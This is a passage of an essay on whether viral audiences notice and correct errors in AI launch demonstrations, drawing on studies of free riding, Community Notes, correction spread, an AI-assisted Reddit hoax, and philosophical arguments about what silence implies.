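*Yes, I'll do it* (2019) reports a larger experiment in which people played once, in groups of 3 to about 100. Their willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as the groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups. Neither result matches the model. *Let George Do It* notes that large groups that have overcome free riding are also easy to find outside the laboratory.

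These results are encouraging for audiences, but the players knew that somebody had to volunteer. A person watching a launch video doesn't know whether there is an error to find, which makes looking less worthwhile. Suppose the viewer thinks that one demonstration in twenty contains an error. Even if a search were certain to find it, the expected benefit would be 0.05b. If searching took effort equivalent to 0.2b, nobody would search, whether in a crowd or alone. The full benefit, b, may also be tiny for each viewer.

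The model is therefore more useful when applied separately to searching and to speaking. Few people search, but anyone who finds an error knows that it exists and can post about it in a minute. The speaking game also has far fewer players, because only people who know about the error can take part. A railway conductor who spots a wrong departure time in an AI's travel plan may be one of five people who know, but will probably see a million views and assume there are hundreds.

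The model also leaves out the rewards for being first. If a finder gains credit worth more than c, acting beats waiting whatever others do, and the dilemma disappears. Dmitri Brereton's post about Bing led to interviews and a dispute over credit, which suggests that people wanted to be first rather than hoping somebody else would do the job. When people want credit, a larger audience helps, because exposing an error brings more attention if more people have seen it.

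But people get credit for finding errors that others want to read about, which gives them little reason to do the duller parts of the work. According to Wack and colleagues, prolific writers of Community Notes can appear on unofficial leaderboards, while people who rate the notes have nothing comparable. X also has many experienced raters whose ratings are almost interchangeable, so each can safely leave a difficult note to the others. A checker who spends an evening confirming that a company's figures are correct will get no credit either.

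Real viewers also don't all decide at once. Someone who finds no correction under the video on Monday can look again on Wednesday and then write one. Free riding may therefore delay objections more often than it prevents them. Someone may have noticed Bing's errors early in those six days and waited to see whether anyone else would mention them, but there is no evidence of this.

### What a list of names does to people

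Someone who free rides has thought about the task and decided to leave it to others, but people may also check less in company without deciding to. Youjung Jun, Rachel Meng and Gita Johar of Columbia University tested this in eight online experiments, reported in *Perceived Social Presence Reduces Fact-Checking* (2017). Across the experiments, they recruited more than 2,200 American adults, according to Information Today's *Fact checking and group think*. Half of the claims participants saw were true.

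In the first experiment, 175 participants logged on to a simulated news site and read 36 headlines, including one that scientists had officially declared the Great Barrier Reef dead. They could mark each headline "true" or "false" or flag it for fact-checking, and they earned points that became a small payment. About half saw only their own username on the screen. The others also saw the names of 102 people who were supposedly logged on. The participants who saw the list of names flagged fewer headlines, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Facebook Is Fertile Ground for Fake News*.

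Columbia Business School reported that, across the experiments, people on the simulated news sites flagged 35% fewer statements on average when they believed they were in a group. In an experiment with 371 people, those who saw the headlines as Facebook posts flagged as few as people in a group did, whether or not other names appeared, apparently because the Facebook design alone made them feel that others were present.

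Jun, Meng and Johar considered three explanations: people might free ride on others' checking, follow a social norm of taking others at their word, or feel safer in a crowd and become less vigilant. Several experiments tested the free-riding explanation. The effect persisted when participants learned that they would work and earn rewards independently, so they had nothing to gain from other people's flags. It also persisted when the researchers rewarded flagging and when they penalised it. *You're less apt to fact-check 'fake news' when it's on social media* (Mozes, 2017) reports that the effect persisted even when participants heard that the other people online were not reviewing the same information, which gave them no reason to rely on those people to check it.

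The researchers therefore favoured the third explanation, and Johar compared people in a crowd to animals that feel safer in a herd. The evidence against free riding is fairly good, but it doesn't establish what happens instead. People may rely on others out of habit, even when doing so makes no sense, which would produce the same data. Johar told Mozes that a feeling that "others would bear the responsibility of fact-checking" might also play a part.

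The best support for lowered vigilance came from an exercise meant to raise it. Before the task, some participants were reminded of their duties and obligations in the rest of their lives. The exercise was unrelated to news, yet in a group setting, those who did it flagged nearly twice as many statements as those who did not. Accountability also increased flagging. Participants flagged 18% of statements when they learned that others would see their flags, compared with 11% when they believed their flags were anonymous, according to Columbia Business School. The higher rate matched that of people working alone.

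Participants who saw the list of names greatly underestimated how much the presence of others would affect them. Political loyalty influenced which statements people believed, but it didn't change how much other people's presence affected their flagging.

Participants in these experiments flagged something by clicking once to request a later check. Flags measured suspicion, and a suspicious person still has to find the error. The experiments also came from one team and used similar simulated sites, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. No other team seems to have published a direct replication attempt.

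In the nearest large experiment by other researchers, *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment* (Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues, 2023), 3,157 Americans judged headlines about politics and COVID-19. Those who also had to say whether they would share each headline were worse at telling true ones from false ones. This supports the general idea that social media distracts people from accuracy, but the experiment didn't vary whether other people seemed to be present, and it measured how well participants judged headlines, not whether they checked them.

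Even at full strength, a 35% reduction is small relative to a viral audience. In the earlier example of a million viewers, cutting each viewer's chance by 35% lowers the total from 63% to 48%, the same as losing 350,000 viewers. An audience of two million would more than make up for this if its members were as vigilant as those in an audience of one million. The experiments don't show whether they would be, because they compared people who saw no other names with people who saw about a hundred, while a viewer on X may see a counter showing six million.

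## When someone finds the error, does the audience hear of it?

A viewer can point out an error in a viral post by replying to it, where there may be hundreds of other replies, or by writing a new post. Neither automatically reaches the people who saw the original and moved on.

On X, a post first appears to some of the author's followers and to other people X's software selects. Anyone who reposts it shows it to their own followers, some of whom repost it too. Researchers call the resulting tree of reposts a cascade. A correction starts its own cascade from a different account and need not reach the same people.

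In an invented example, two million people see a company's demonstration and 200,000 see an engineer's correction. If a tenth of the engineer's readers had seen the demonstration, the correction has reached 20,000 of the two million, or 1%. The engineer, who sees 200,000 views, might well think that everybody knows about the error.

Most research on how corrections spread concerns news and rumours, not AI demonstrations. But technology reporters cover AI launches, so viewers may learn of an error from the press, as they did with Bard's claim about the Webb telescope. The research is therefore a better guide to how corrections get lost than to how often launch audiences miss them.

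### True and false stories on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, using six fact-checking organisations to tell true stories from false ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

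The people who spread false stories had fewer followers and were less active than those who spread true ones, so accounts with many followers don't explain the gap. After allowing for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues found that users were 70% more likely to repost a false story than a true one. The false stories were also more novel, in that they had less in common with what users had seen on Twitter over the previous 60 days.

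Fact-checkers might pick unusual stories, so three students checked a further 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The results were nearly identical.

The researchers found the cascades in the main sample by searching for replies that linked to a fact-checking website. Somebody had therefore posted a fact-check directly under these stories, yet many of the false ones still spread widely. Some of the replies may have come after most of the reposts, too late for most of the audience.

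False stories seem to spread by much the same process as true ones but to be more infectious. The false stories had also passed through longer chains of reposts, which suggested a different process, but this difference in shape disappeared when Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later compared true and false cascades of equal size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, the pattern of reposts did not show which was false (Stanford University, 2021).

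A small difference in infectiousness can have a large effect. Suppose that each person who shares a post leads r others to share it, on average. If r is below 1, the average number of people who share it is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, two people share the post. With r 70% higher, at 0.85, nearly seven do.

But a correction won't necessarily spread less than the error. Vosoughi and colleagues compared true stories with false ones, not errors with their corrections, and a correction is sometimes more novel than the error. Far more people will share the news that Google's chatbot got a fact wrong in its own advertisement than will share a corrected operating margin.

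### Sharing without opening

A correction may also be behind a link that most people never open. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that people shared the link without clicking on it about 75% of the time. S. Shyam Sundar, the study's corresponding author, told Penn State that this was "a big surprise" because he had assumed that people read what they share. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* puts the total at about 80 billion such shares over four years.

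Some of those people may have read the article elsewhere, and the data cover only Facebook. Still, the result suggests that many viewers never opened Google's account of the Gemini video or Cursor's cautious blog post about its browser.

People who object also have to reach readers who see only the headline. Those readers learn almost nothing from "Questions over AI launch", but a headline that gives both the wrong figure and the right one corrects the error for them too.

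### How Community Notes chooses a correction

Community Notes avoids part of this problem because X displays the note under the post. Under a simple majority, a large group could vote through notes that attacked its opponents, so X requires agreement between raters who usually disagree before it shows a note.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the model at the core of the system. Users rate a note as not helpful (0), somewhat helpful (0.5) or helpful (1), and the model predicts each rating as

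rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a general baseline and i_u is how generous the rater tends to be. f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the model estimates from the pattern of ratings. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. i_n measures how helpful people find the note regardless of side. A note appears publicly only if its i_n is at least 0.40, its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions.

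If 20 people on one side rate a note helpful and 20 on the other rate it unhelpful, the model attributes most of the difference to viewpoint, and i_n stays low. If all 40 rate it helpful, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so i_n rises.

The model also pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings. If r is the average part of the ratings that the other terms leave unexplained, and k is the number of ratings, then

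i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

A note with r = 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with r = 0.5 needs 36. This requirement stops a handful of friends from getting a note published, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that met every other core condition. A third of them had a high enough average and lacked only enough ratings. Waiting often doesn't help, because 44% of the older notes in this group got no more ratings from eligible raters after their first day.

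People with opposed politics could probably agree that a bar in OpenAI's GPT-5 chart was too short for its label. They might find it harder to agree on a note that called Google's Gemini video misleading, since Google had disclosed some of the editing. Enthusiasts and sceptics about AI may not divide along political lines, and a single viewpoint score per person can't represent both their politics and their view of AI well.

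### How many notes appear, and how late

Most proposed notes never become public. Laprevotte puts the published share at 9%. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found 10.1% for English-language posts between October 2022 and June 2024. *Community Notes* (2025) reports an average of 10.9% across the languages with more than 1,000 notes. Meta, which runs a similar system, publishes 6%, according to Laprevotte. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share on X had been broadly falling since May 2024.

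The share of posts that display a note matters more to readers, because several people may write notes for the same post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X eventually displayed one on 16.9% of them. Another analysis, which Laprevotte cites, puts the share at 9%.

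Both figures leave out posts for which nobody proposed a note, so neither measures the share of misleading posts that get a correction. Slaughter and colleagues say they could not tell from their data how many misleading posts go without a note. Some proposed notes are also wrong or unnecessary, so neither figure should ideally reach 100%.

Notes that do appear are usually late. Chuai and colleagues measured a median of 18.1 hours between the post and the note, while posts took an average of 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours but a mean of 65.7, because some notes take many days.

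For posts about health, most of the delay comes before there is a note to rate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anybody wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the raters reached a verdict.

To measure what notes achieve, Slaughter and colleagues compared each post that got a note with a weighted mix of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Once a note was up, the post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. The difference comes from everything that happened before the note appeared, and it grows with the delay:

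| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts with fast notes may differ from posts with slow ones in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. In the slowest group, views grew 13.6% more than expected after the notes appeared, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts people had stopped viewing.

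The averages in this study also give a rough estimate of how many of a post's views come before its note. Two days after its note appeared, the average post had 2.73 million views. The note had prevented about 160,000 more, or 13.5% of the views the post would otherwise have gained in those two days. The post would therefore have gained about 1.2 million views in that time without the note, and it gained about 1.0 million with it. The other 1.7 million views, or 63% of the total, came before the note. These are views, not people, and some of the later viewers presumably didn't read the note either.

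Chuai and colleagues estimated a larger effect, a 62% fall in reposts after the note. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls it curious that the same researchers elsewhere found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results can be right if most sharing happens before the note appears.

A note also makes the author more likely to delete the post. Authors deleted 17.3% of the posts with a visible note and 9.8% of those without one, and Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes roughly doubled the odds of deletion. But the note disappears with the post. Deleting a post, like Google's replacement of the Gouda advertisement, keeps new viewers from seeing the error but doesn't inform people who already saw it.

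A correction may also fail to reach people who see a copy of the claim. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky, a rival network, for 340 claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026. They found 140 of the claims, in 916 posts. For almost half of those posts, a suitable note already existed on X when the post appeared, but users had no way to see it on Bluesky. X does reuse notes on posts with the same image or video, so a note on a launch video could also appear on other copies of the clip on X. It would not appear on a written summary of what the clip seemed to show.

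### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes. The largest, the Community Writer, belongs to the SpaceXAI team that runs Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who built it, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 it proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X displayed. X displayed 86% more notes per day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

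The program starts from posts that users have questioned, either by formally requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot something like "@grok is this true?" One model predicts which of these posts are likely to end up with a public note. Two versions of Grok then research the claim and draft notes, and further models reject weak drafts. After submission, another model uses early ratings to identify and delete notes that seem bound to fail, which saves raters time. People's ratings still determine which notes appear.

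AI mostly adds notes to posts that had none. Among posts with a public note, 42% had no note from a human writer. When the Community Writer program and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the program was first 60% of the time.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker, found that AI-written notes got more positive ratings than human-written ones on the same posts, according to Arora and colleagues. But people who miss a fluent error in a demonstration can also miss one in a note. Miller and colleagues cite a check that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, though the check dates from 2024, before AI writers joined.

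The program can't help with an error that nobody suspects, because even its largest feed includes only posts that at least one user has questioned. SpaceXAI also competes with many of the companies whose demonstrations its program might correct, so it matters that users outside the company make the final decision.

### What readers make of a correction

Ordinary comments can appear within minutes because they need no approval. *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) tested how such comments affect readers in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, using more than 170,000 observations. Participants saw true and false posts on subjects such as climate change and 5G, some with comments from strangers disputing the post. They judged how accurate each post was and how likely they were to like or share it.

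Comments that disputed false posts significantly reduced belief in those posts in 25 of 29 statistical tests. All but one version of the comments that wrongly disputed true posts also lowered belief in them, and a news organisation's logo on the post did not prevent this. Some of the comments contained no argument. For example, the top comment under a true report from the German broadcaster Tagesschau about record melting due to Sahara dust was "Fearmongering".

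Stöckel and colleagues supported comments with likes, further comments that agreed, or a link to a fact-checking website, but none of these clearly increased the comments' effect. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking reacted much like everyone else. The researchers conclude that readers process comments superficially, and that a comment expressing doubt affects them mainly because it is the last thing they read.

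If that is right, a false alarm about an AI demonstration can reduce trust as much as a sound objection can. Readers who saw only the mistaken complaint about Bing's pet vacuum, for example, would probably have trusted a correct answer less.

The effects may also be small. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants saw short corrections under four of the false posts. The corrections reduced belief and willingness to share by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale, or 1% to 12%, and most of the reductions were not statistically significant. Links to fact-checks made no significant difference here either, and the corrections did not make people trust the remaining false posts more.

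The two studies conflict less than they seem. A statistically significant result means that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large, and Stöckel and colleagues had far more data, so they could detect smaller effects. Altay and colleagues collected their data in March 2021, when few British participants believed the false posts in the first place, which left little for a correction to change. They add that longer corrections might have worked better.

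Both teams put the comment directly under the post, where participants could hardly miss it. Their results apply to people who have seen the correction, but people on a real site may never scroll down to it.

### The food-delivery hoax

In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user, claiming to be a software engineer at a food-delivery company, wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score". The company supposedly gave a high score to drivers who immediately accepted bad orders, then hid the well-paid orders from them. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views.

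Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, the reporter who runs the technology newsletter, wanted the story and tried to confirm it. He contacted the user, who answered within nine minutes and sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge. The next day the user sent an 18-page "confidential" technical paper, full of charts and formulas, that seemed to describe the scoring system.

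Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first, because it resembled real AI papers and he didn't know enough to see that it was nonsense. He grew suspicious as he read on. The paper supported every allegation in the post, including ones that had nothing to do with the score, and proposed listening for crying through drivers' phones. When Newton asked for a colleague who could help explain it, the user replied, "Not really".

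Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, which can detect SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google puts in images its AI makes. The check indicated that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. The user said goodbye and deleted the messaging account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company read the paper for Newton and pointed out mistakes, explaining that companies don't set out sinister plans in documents like this.

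The watermark proved only that the badge was fake, and a real employee might conceivably send a fake badge to stay anonymous. But the watermark, the paper, and the refusal to give a name together left no good reason to believe the story. Uber Eats and DoorDash denied that the post was about them or that they did anything it described.

Newton notes that a fake paper of this length would once have taken so long to write that the effort made it credible, but AI can now generate one within minutes. Checking the evidence still took a reporter's time and an engineer's knowledge.

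Reddit commenters also had doubts by the time Newton confronted the user. Some had noticed that the post was in much better English than the user's replies, and others found it odd that a software engineer would rely on library wifi to stay anonymous. Reddit users could read these doubts under the original post, but a screenshot of the post doesn't include the comments, so people who saw only the screenshot on X would have missed them.

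## Do people read silence as approval, and are they right to?

Some people who saw only a screenshot of the food-delivery hoax may have believed it more because they noticed nobody disputing it. Experiments can show whether people draw this inference. Whether the inference is sound depends on how likely they were to hear about an error if there was one.

### Headlines without a warning

After the 2016 American election, Facebook began marking some false news stories as disputed. Fact-checkers could cover only a small share of stories, so an unmarked story might have passed a check or never been checked. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether readers would assume that unmarked stories had passed.

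In their first study, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no warnings. The others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These effects are tiny, perhaps because many participants overlooked the warnings.

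The second study used a warning that was hard to overlook, the word FALSE in red across the picture. The participants, 1,568 social media users, said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw no stamps, another saw FALSE on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw TRUE on three quarters of the true ones. All of them knew that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines.

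| Headline | No stamps | FALSE stamps only | FALSE and TRUE stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

In the group that saw only FALSE stamps, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding TRUE stamps slightly reversed this effect. The participants' explanations fit this pattern. In the group with only FALSE stamps, 38.3% believed that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% in the group with both stamps.

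It made sense for these people to trust unstamped headlines more. Each participant in the FALSE-only group saw 20 headlines without a stamp, and 16 of those (80%) were true, compared with 50% of all the headlines. The reasoning went wrong only for the four unstamped headlines that were false.

The harm this does depends on what share of false headlines get no warning. A FALSE stamp lowered willingness to share by 13.7 percentage points, and a missing stamp raised it by 6.4. On these figures, warnings reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if at least 32% of those headlines get one (6.4 divided by the sum of 13.7 and 6.4). Pennycook and colleagues also put the break-even point at about a third, but they note that a missing warning may matter less when people think most headlines go unchecked. Community Notes displays notes on well under a third of the posts for which somebody has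 proposed one, though not all of those posts are misleading.

Other studies give reasons to doubt that people read a missing warning as approval. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found that tags on some headlines did not change how accurate people thought the untagged ones were. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) reports that a general warning about misleading articles, which they also tested, made people doubt true news as well. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman found warning labels on Twitter made no overall difference to how people interacted with posts, and if readers barely notice labels, they can't conclude much from a missing one.

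None of these experiments used an AI demonstration. The effect might be weaker for a video on a company's own website, where viewers don't expect a fact-checker's warning, and stronger on X, where they may have seen a Community Note under a rival company's post.

### Silence from other viewers

Other viewers' silence is harder to interpret than a missing warning. *The Sounds of Silence*, a paper about consumers, raises the possibility that people might assume silent members of a group agree with those who speak, that silence usually means disagreement, or that silent people share the observer's own opinion. An enthusiast who reads enthusiastic comments under a launch video could therefore assume that silent viewers are enthusiastic too, either because the commenters are or because the enthusiast is.

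In live conversation, a pause tends to suggest disagreement. In-Mind's *When conversations flow* describes an experiment in which participants watched a video of three people talking, in versions that differed only by a brief silence. Participants who watched the version without the silence thought the three people agreed more. A presenter who says something false to a room of reporters may therefore notice an awkward pause. Online viewers produce no such pause. Some close the video, and the comments from those who stay appear one after another without a gap.

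In *Breaking the Spiral of Silence*, Huang and Ho (2025) had college students discuss controversial political and economic issues. Students with socially unwelcome views often kept quiet, and the others paid little attention to who was silent. When the researchers made the silence more noticeable, students judged the group's opinions more accurately and expressed more varied opinions themselves.

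This suggests that people may forget the silent viewers and take the comments for the opinion of the whole audience, which is a different mistake from reading silence as approval. If a post has six million views and 2,000 replies, the replies come from a tiny and probably unusual minority. Expressing a political opinion is riskier than correcting a chart, so Huang and Ho's students may have had more reason to keep quiet than a launch audience does.

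### How two opinions can decide for a crowd

Viewers also see what others do, such as praising or reposting a video. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who watch one another can all make the same mistake. Economists call this an information cascade, which is different from a tree of reposts. It begins when people have good reason to follow earlier decisions whatever their own evidence suggests.

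Suppose a demonstration is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and each viewer has a private hunch about it that is right two times out of three. Viewers take turns praising or criticising it. Each sees what earlier viewers said, but not their hunches.

Ines goes first and has only her own hunch to go on, so if she praises the demonstration, everyone can tell her hunch was favourable. Omar goes next. If his hunch is also favourable, he praises it too. If it is unfavourable, the two hunches cancel out, and we can suppose he then trusts his own and criticises.

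If both people before Ruth have praised the demonstration, she knows of two favourable hunches before she considers her own. Even if hers is unfavourable, the evidence is two to one in favour, so she praises it. Paul, who follows her, realises that Ruth would have praised it whatever her own hunch, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

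If the demonstration is faulty, the chance that Ines and Omar both have a wrong hunch is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. The chance that both are right is 4/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two viewers start afresh. The chance that the crowd settles on praise for a faulty demonstration is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%

The chance that the crowd reaches the wrong verdict stays at 20% whether a hundred people follow or a million. If somebody instead collected a thousand people's hunches separately, the majority view would almost never be wrong. The crowd has the information it needs, but a third of the viewers of a sound demonstration, and two thirds of the viewers of a faulty one, have doubts they never express.

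Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns of three balls each. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other urn held the reverse. Participants took turns drawing a ball from one of the urns, looking at it privately and announcing which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which one was possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

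These participants knew that everybody before them had drawn a ball. A viewer can't be sure that earlier sharers looked at any evidence, because people often share links they haven't opened. A repost may not reflect even a hunch. But cascades are fragile. When thousands of decisions rest on two hunches, one person with solid evidence can reverse them, as a developer might by posting the compiler's errors.

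### "I would have heard by now"

Some inferences from silence are good. People in Paris don't need to check each morning that the Eiffel Tower is still standing, because news of its collapse would reach them within minutes. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, restates the conditions under which silence supports a belief. The community must include people who would find out about an event and report it quickly, and their reports must reach the person who relies on them. Enough time must also have passed, since silence a minute after an event means little.

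Whether these conditions are met depends on the world, not on how things seem to the person. Two viewers can notice the same silence and draw the same conclusion from it, yet only one may have good support for the belief, because only that viewer's sources would have caught the error. Levy accepts that people often can't tell which position they are in. This describes the viewer of a launch video well, though some philosophers find it unsatisfying.

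Levy also explains that the reasoning fails when a claim is too minor or obscure to make the news. If a YouTube video puts the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, while the accepted range is 2.5 to 4, a viewer can't dismiss the video on the grounds that the news would have reported such a small change. The same is true of the date of a Bronze Age volcanic eruption. By this standard, a single demonstration can contain some claims that silence supports and others that it doesn't. In February 2023, people could safely have inferred from silence that Microsoft had put a chatbot into Bing, but not that Gap's operating margin was 5.9%.

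Levy is mainly interested in objections that nobody answers. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues that laypeople can trust experts only if the experts publicly answer even bad objections. Levy replies that laypeople who can't judge an objection can't judge the answer either, but they can still reason that a good objection would have changed expert opinion and that they would have heard about the change.

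In climate science, silence about an objection is plausibly evidence that the objection is weak, because many researchers would take up a strong one. But when a company ignores a complaint about its own demonstration, its silence is poor evidence that the complaint is unfounded, because the company has a motive to ignore good complaints as well as bad ones.

### Does a silent audience accept what it hears?

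A viewer might also reason that because none of the thousands of people who watched the demonstration rejected it, they must have accepted it. Goldberg defends a similar inference for ordinary conversation in *Conversational Pressure* (2020). *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) illustrates it with two friends. Charly tells Burcu that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen". Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody" but says nothing.

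Goldberg's argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people in a conversation cooperate. Burcu's silence is uncooperative because it may leave Charly with false beliefs about Queen and about Burcu's opinion. Everyone in a conversation therefore has a reason to voice disagreement, and everyone knows this. So Charly may presume that Burcu has not rejected the claim, unless there is reason to think otherwise.

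Goldberg accepts that the presumption lapses if the listener is part of a huge crowd, if objecting would be costly or impolite, if the matter is trivial, or if the exchange is not a cooperative conversation. A viral launch video has a huge audience and involves no conversation, and most viewers would consider Gap's operating margin trivial. Even if Goldberg is right about Charly and Burcu, the argument doesn't support taking a launch audience's silence as acceptance.

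Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, thinks the presumption also fails in ordinary conversation. People save their objections for important occasions so that others will keep listening. People with little power may have a lot to lose by speaking. Some people are shy, some cultures discourage open disagreement, and silence can signal dissent as well as assent. Often people are tired or busy. Lackey argues that these circumstances are too common to treat as exceptions to a rule, and that an observer usually can't tell which of them applies.

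Goldberg replies that other reasonable presumptions also have many exceptions. For example, people generally believe what others tell them, although they know that some speakers are unreliable. Goldberg also addresses the silence of oppressed people. *Silence Misinterpreted* argues that the presumption helps explain why silencing them is wrong, since others then mistake their silence for agreement.

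Klieber prefers to judge each case separately, because silence can convey rejection even when none of Goldberg's exceptions applies. *Eloquent Silences* goes further and argues that when people use silence to communicate, it does not usually express acceptance and often signals that something is wrong with the conversation.

The case-by-case approach seems better suited to audiences, because it involves examining the arrangements that give silence a meaning. Some organisations adopt a proposal if nobody objects, which can work when every member has received the proposal, knows the deadline and understands that silence will count as consent. Viewers of a launch video have not agreed to treat silence that way.

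Goldberg and Lackey also disagree about the duty to object. By Goldberg's argument, everyone in a cooperative conversation has much the same reason to speak up. Lackey holds that the duty is greater for people with authority or expertise, because others are more likely to believe them and they usually risk less. A paediatrician should therefore do more than an ordinary citizen to correct falsehoods about vaccines. Presumably a well-known AI researcher has a stronger duty than a student to correct a false claim in a demonstration.

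In *The Duty to Object*, Lackey (2020) compares this duty to charity and argues that it belongs to communities, not individuals. If so, AI researchers may have a shared duty to make sure someone corrects a false claim, but each of them can reasonably leave a particular correction to a colleague. This is a plausible view of the ethics, but it makes one researcher's silence even less informative. Any such duty also makes silence informative only if people usually fulfil it.

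### What silence is worth

Suppose that a viewer has heard no objection to a demonstration. Let d be the chance that an objection would have reached this viewer by now if the demonstration contained an error. For simplicity, suppose also that correct demonstrations never draw objections. The chance of silence is then 1 if the demonstration is correct and 1 − d if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says to multiply the odds by the ratio of these two chances:

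odds of correctness after silence = odds before × 1/(1 − d)

A viewer who was 80% confident beforehand had odds of 4 to 1. If d is 0.5, silence doubles those odds to 8 to 1, or about 89% confidence.

| d | Odds multiplied by | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.18 | 54% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% | 97.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 99.75% |

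The second study by Pennycook and colleagues fits this formula exactly. Half of the headlines were true, and three quarters of the false ones had a stamp, so d was 0.75 and a missing stamp multiplied the odds by four. That raises the probability that a headline is true from 50% to 80%, which matches the share of unstamped headlines that were true. Participants could work this out roughly because the researchers had told them how many headlines Snopes had checked, whereas viewers of a launch video are told nothing similar.

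IoIC (2026), a professional body for internal communication, advises organisations that silence is informative "in proportion to" how likely a signal was to appear if there had been a problem. Silence does become more informative as that likelihood, d, rises, but not proportionally. Raising d from 0 to 0.5 doubles the odds that there is no problem, and so does raising it from 0.98 to 0.99. Silence is therefore strong evidence only when a problem would almost certainly have drawn an objection.

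Most viewers of most demonstrations are far from certain to hear about an error if there is one, because few people check, some who find an error leave others to report it, and corrections often miss the original audience. In the earlier example of four steps with an 80% chance each, the chance of hearing about an error (d) is 0.41, so silence raises a viewer's confidence that the demonstration is correct from 80% to only 87%.

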